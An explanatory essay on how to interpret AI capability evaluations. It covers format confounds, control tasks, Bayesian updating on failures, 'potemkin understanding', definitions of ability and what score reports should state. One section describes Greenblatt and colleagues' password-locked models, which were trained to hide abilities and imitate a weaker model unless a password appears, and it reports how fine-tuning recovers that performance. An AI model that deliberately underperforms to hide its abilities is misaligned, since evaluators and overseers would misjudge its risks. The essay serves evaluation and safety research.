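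An easier check is to ask how well a system without the ability would do with the same help. Someone who knows no French can translate words with a dictionary, and a random guesser gets half of two-option questions right, but commas in the numbers don't help a system that can't add.

### Checks to run after a failure

Reading a sample of the failed answers is the easiest way to find a faulty test, so it makes sense to start there. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, mention a study in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at coding after an update because the grader mishandled a superficial change in how the model laid out its code.

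A control task keeps the difficult format but makes the content easy. For a maths test in JSON, the researcher can give the model the answer and ask it to fill in the fields. If the model fails, the format alone can cause failure, and the maths score is poor evidence of its mathematical ability. If it succeeds, the format alone doesn't explain failure on the real test, but the model may still be unable to do the maths while keeping track of the fields. The control also has to be as long as the real task, because a model that copies three moves of the Tower of Hanoi correctly may still make a mistake when it copies 255.

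The researcher can then keep the content and change only the format, preferably in several ways. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a study in which changing the order of multiple-choice answers changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. Replacing the option letters with unusual characters lowered accuracy by about 5 points on average. Neither change affects what the model has to know, so a score from a single version can be badly wrong in either direction. For example, a model that favours the first option will score too high if the right answer often comes first. Averaging over several orders avoids this. If the model does badly in every format, it is more likely to lack the ability, unless all the formats share a demand such as a short token limit.

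Error patterns can help show whether a failure comes from the format or from a missing ability. Errors caused by the format should depend on features of the format, as when GPT-3.5 kept getting the fourth digit of a sum wrong, where a new token began. If the ability is missing, errors should become more common as the content gets harder. The two patterns can be hard to tell apart. In letter counting, for example, a longer word has both more tokens and more letters to count.

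Comparing a model's errors with people's is riskier. Fodor notes that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts did about twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest ones, while language models scored about the same on both. Fodor concludes that the models probably use a different method from people, and suggests they may rely on superficial shortcuts. The difference in method is plausible, but it isn't good evidence of shortcuts. A question can be hard for people because few of them have read about the subject, and that may not make it harder for a model trained on much of the literature.

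When a new prompt or harness raises the score, the researcher should test it on tasks its designers never saw. If the gain disappears, the prompt or harness probably contained part of the solution. For example, a harness that replays human moves works only on games someone has already solved. A gain that carries over to new tasks shows that the change is general, as adding commas should be for long sums if they correct the grouping of digits. But a general change may still supply the ability itself, as a calculator does for someone who can't add.

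Testing people under the same conditions shows how difficult the format is for someone who has the ability. If competent people also fail in the odd format, a model's failure there is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. If people succeed, the format may still be hard for a model. Millière and Rathkopf note that people who can look back at a shuffled alphabet may have no trouble tracking positions in it, while GPT-4 counted unreliably. People and models should also get the same instructions, examples and practice, since people's lead over models on nested clauses disappeared once Lampinen gave the models a few examples.

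### What brief fine-tuning can reveal

Fine-tuning is further training, often on a small set of examples. If fine-tuning on a few examples in the odd format restores a model's score, the model probably had the ability already, since so few examples can hardly teach it mathematics.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this reasoning on models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They tried to recover the good answers by fine-tuning the models on prompts without the password. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, finding mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

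On the tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information. Examples from one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. In one variation, the trigger was the format of the questions and answers instead of a password. This created an artificial format gap, which fine-tuning closed about as easily as with passwords.

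Fine-tuning can also miss an ability that is there:

- When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues say that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 Anthropic evaluation, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude.
- When the researchers gave no examples and only rewarded correct answers, the method often worked, but it did worse in maths. The locked model was imitating one so bad at maths that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.
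- In a small experiment with models trained from scratch, those with the lock built in from the start needed two to four times as many examples as those locked afterwards.

Abilities that stay hidden for natural reasons may be harder to recover than those in the password-locked models. The researchers had trained those models specifically to do well with the password, and the lock was a simple rule.

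The opposite mistake is to teach the ability during fine-tuning and then conclude that it was there all along. A researcher can check for this by using the same examples to fine-tune a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves as much, it learned the task from the examples. Harding and Sharadin consider a fine-tuned model strictly a different model, but accept success after very little training as indirect evidence about the original. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

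### How much a failure should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has an ability after it fails a test:

P(able | fails) = P(fails | able) × P(able) / [P(fails | able) × P(able) + P(fails | unable) × P(unable)]

Suppose that before the test, the model is as likely to have the ability as not, and that models without it fail 98% of the time. In an odd format, models with the ability fail 60% of the time. In a natural format, they fail 10% of the time. The results are:

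| Format | Chance of ability after a failure | Chance of ability after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.98) = 38% | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02) = 95% |
| Natural | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.98) = 9% | 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.02) = 98% |

A failure in the unusual format lowers the chance that the model has the ability only from 50% to 38%, which is hardly enough to conclude anything. A success in either format is strong evidence that the model has the ability.

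More questions in the same odd format may not help. If competent models failed each question independently, ten failures in a row would lower the chance to about 0.7%. But the format might instead defeat the same 60% of competent models every time and never trouble the other 40%. In that case, ten failures leave the chance at 42%:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.98¹⁰) = 0.42

This is slightly higher than after one failure, because a model without the ability has about an 18% chance of at least one lucky answer in ten questions. A test with thousands of questions in one format can therefore measure a score very precisely and still provide little evidence about the ability.

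A control task is more useful. Suppose competent models that pass the control fail the real test only 15% of the time, and that passing the control doesn't depend on the ability. A model that passes the control and then fails the test has a 13% chance of having the ability, or 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.98).

Nobody knows these failure rates exactly. One way to estimate the 60% is to take questions that models answer correctly in a natural format and count how many they fail in the odd one. This assumes that a correct answer in the natural format shows the ability, which isn't always true.

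### When success overstates understanding

The example assumed that a model without the ability passes only 2% of the time, but for some tests the true figure may be far higher. If 90% of models without the ability pass and 98% of models with it do, a pass raises the chance that a model has the ability only from 50% to 52%.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams written for people can have this weakness when models take them. A few questions can test a person's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand it in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write bad ones. If a model can define a haiku correctly without knowing how to use the concept, the definition is not good evidence of understanding. The researchers call this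 "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could also use it:

| Task | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 |
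| Write an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 |

The researchers doubled the error rate in the first row so that 1 would mean guessing. The models actually misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples.

The gap is large enough to show that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept. It is less clear that the gap shows a lack of understanding, because using a concept also takes other skills. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues interpret such combinations as a sign of incoherence. But GPT-4o may have understood the scheme and had trouble finding a rhyme, which requires knowing how words sound. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think no person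 who understood the concept would make, but they don't report human scores on the same tasks.

They also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini in under 2%. In another test, the models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded their own answers. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on this second measure of coherence.

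### Ability as success when a model "tries"

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin think that succeeding reliably under some conditions is not enough for a model to have an ability. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model would give the right answer without adding the numbers.

Their own definition adds a condition. A model has an ability if there are some circumstances in which, whenever it "tries" to do the task, it reliably succeeds. They use "tries" as shorthand and don't claim that models have intentions. It means that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the output. They propose testing this with two kinds of change:

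1. Change something that matters to the task. If 23 becomes 24, the answer should change.
2. Change something that doesn't matter. If "23 + 34" becomes "the sum of 23 and 34", the answer should stay the same.

An evaluator would run many questions under several sets of conditions, throw out the answers that fail this test, and see whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under any one set.

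The definition works well for GPT-3.5's long sums. With commas, the model got 88 of 90 right, which it could hardly have done unless its answers depended on the numbers. It reliably succeeds under that set of conditions, so by the definition it can add long numbers, despite its errors without commas.

The grammar test is harder to interpret. davinci3 answered "yes" about 89% of the time, and making a sentence ungrammatical often didn't change its answer. By the two-part test, many of these answers weren't attempts to judge grammar, so the evaluator would exclude them. This fits the view that the question was the problem, but a model that knew no grammar might also say "yes" to everything, and those answers would never count against it. Harding and Sharadin accept that the evidence is weaker when few attempts remain, and suggest looking at the model's internal states in such cases.

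They could still credit davinci3 with tracking grammar, because they allow evaluators to read a model's probabilities directly, and davinci3 was nearly perfect by that measure. They define the model as the function that calculates those probabilities, and treat the tokenizer, prompt and harness as conditions around it. But they add that very complex software around a model may create a new model. They don't say how complex the software must be, so their definition doesn't settle whether a model that runs a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi has solved the puzzle itself.

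### Conditions for a safety evaluator, a buyer and a scientist

In Fan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of hard maths problems in free text and 10% when it had to reply with a function call. Which result matters depends on why someone wants to know how capable the model is.

A safety evaluator wants to know the most anyone could get out of the model, so 60% is only a starting point. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on finding hidden abilities, notes that people have sometimes discovered abilities long after a model's release. METR offers guidance on approximating the "full potential capability of an AI agent" when the evaluator may not have brought it all out, along with checks that the results are meaningful. METR has also outlined research that could help evaluators choose a "safety margin" for later improvements.

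According to PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks*, a machine-written summary, evaluators first make a basic effort to get good performance, then examine the remaining failures and judge whether more work could easily fix them. METR described its example protocol as a "beta" and an early working draft.

For this purpose, it often doesn't matter whether a tool removed a demand or supplied the ability. If a model can plan a cyberattack only with a code interpreter, an attacker can give it one. The distinction does matter when the attacker would already need the dangerous knowledge to provide the help. The evaluator may also need to test the model without its safety filters. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a filter that blocks every harmful answer. With the filter, the model can't cause that harm, but it still has the ability, which matters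 if someone steals its weights.

A buyer should test the product as staff or customers will use it, with the same filters, prompts and software. If that software forces a function call, GPT-4o-mini's 10% is the relevant score, and the buyer should change the software or choose another model. Memorized answers may be acceptable. Harding and Sharadin compare this to an auctioneer's employee who recognizes forged vases only because he has seen them all before, and so can do the job only until a new vase arrives.

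A scientist wants to explain the 50-point difference itself, which may require testing conditions that no customer would choose, such as asking for the same function call with room to write out the steps. The scientist should change one condition at a time, whereas the safety evaluator can change everything at once if that raises the score.

### What a score report should state

Readers can't tell these cases apart from a single percentage. A useful report would state:

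- the claim, stated precisely enough to show which demands belong to it, such as "adds long numbers typed without commas"
- the exact model version, date, reasoning setting and token limit
- the prompts, including any worked examples, and how much the score varied between wordings
- the required output format, whether software enforced it, and whether the model had room to reason first
- the share of invalid, unfinished and refused replies, separately from the accuracy of the rest
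- what the harness remembered, which tools it offered and what the run cost
- how much effort went into improving the prompts and harness for each model, and which tasks the developers used
- the results of any control task, and the conditions under which people took the test

Reports that rank models also need to consider whether using the same prompts for every model is fair. HELM, a large set of language-model tests, does this by design. Harding and Sharadin argue that it can be unfair because the same prompt may hinder one model more than another. They would compare models by testing each under the conditions that suit it best, provided that those conditions don't give away the answer.

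Under their approach, a company that spends a month improving the prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's will probably find that its own model scores higher. Testing each model with a shared setup and again with its own best setup would show whether the ranking depends on the kind of setup. Evaluators should give every model the same budget for finding its best setup.
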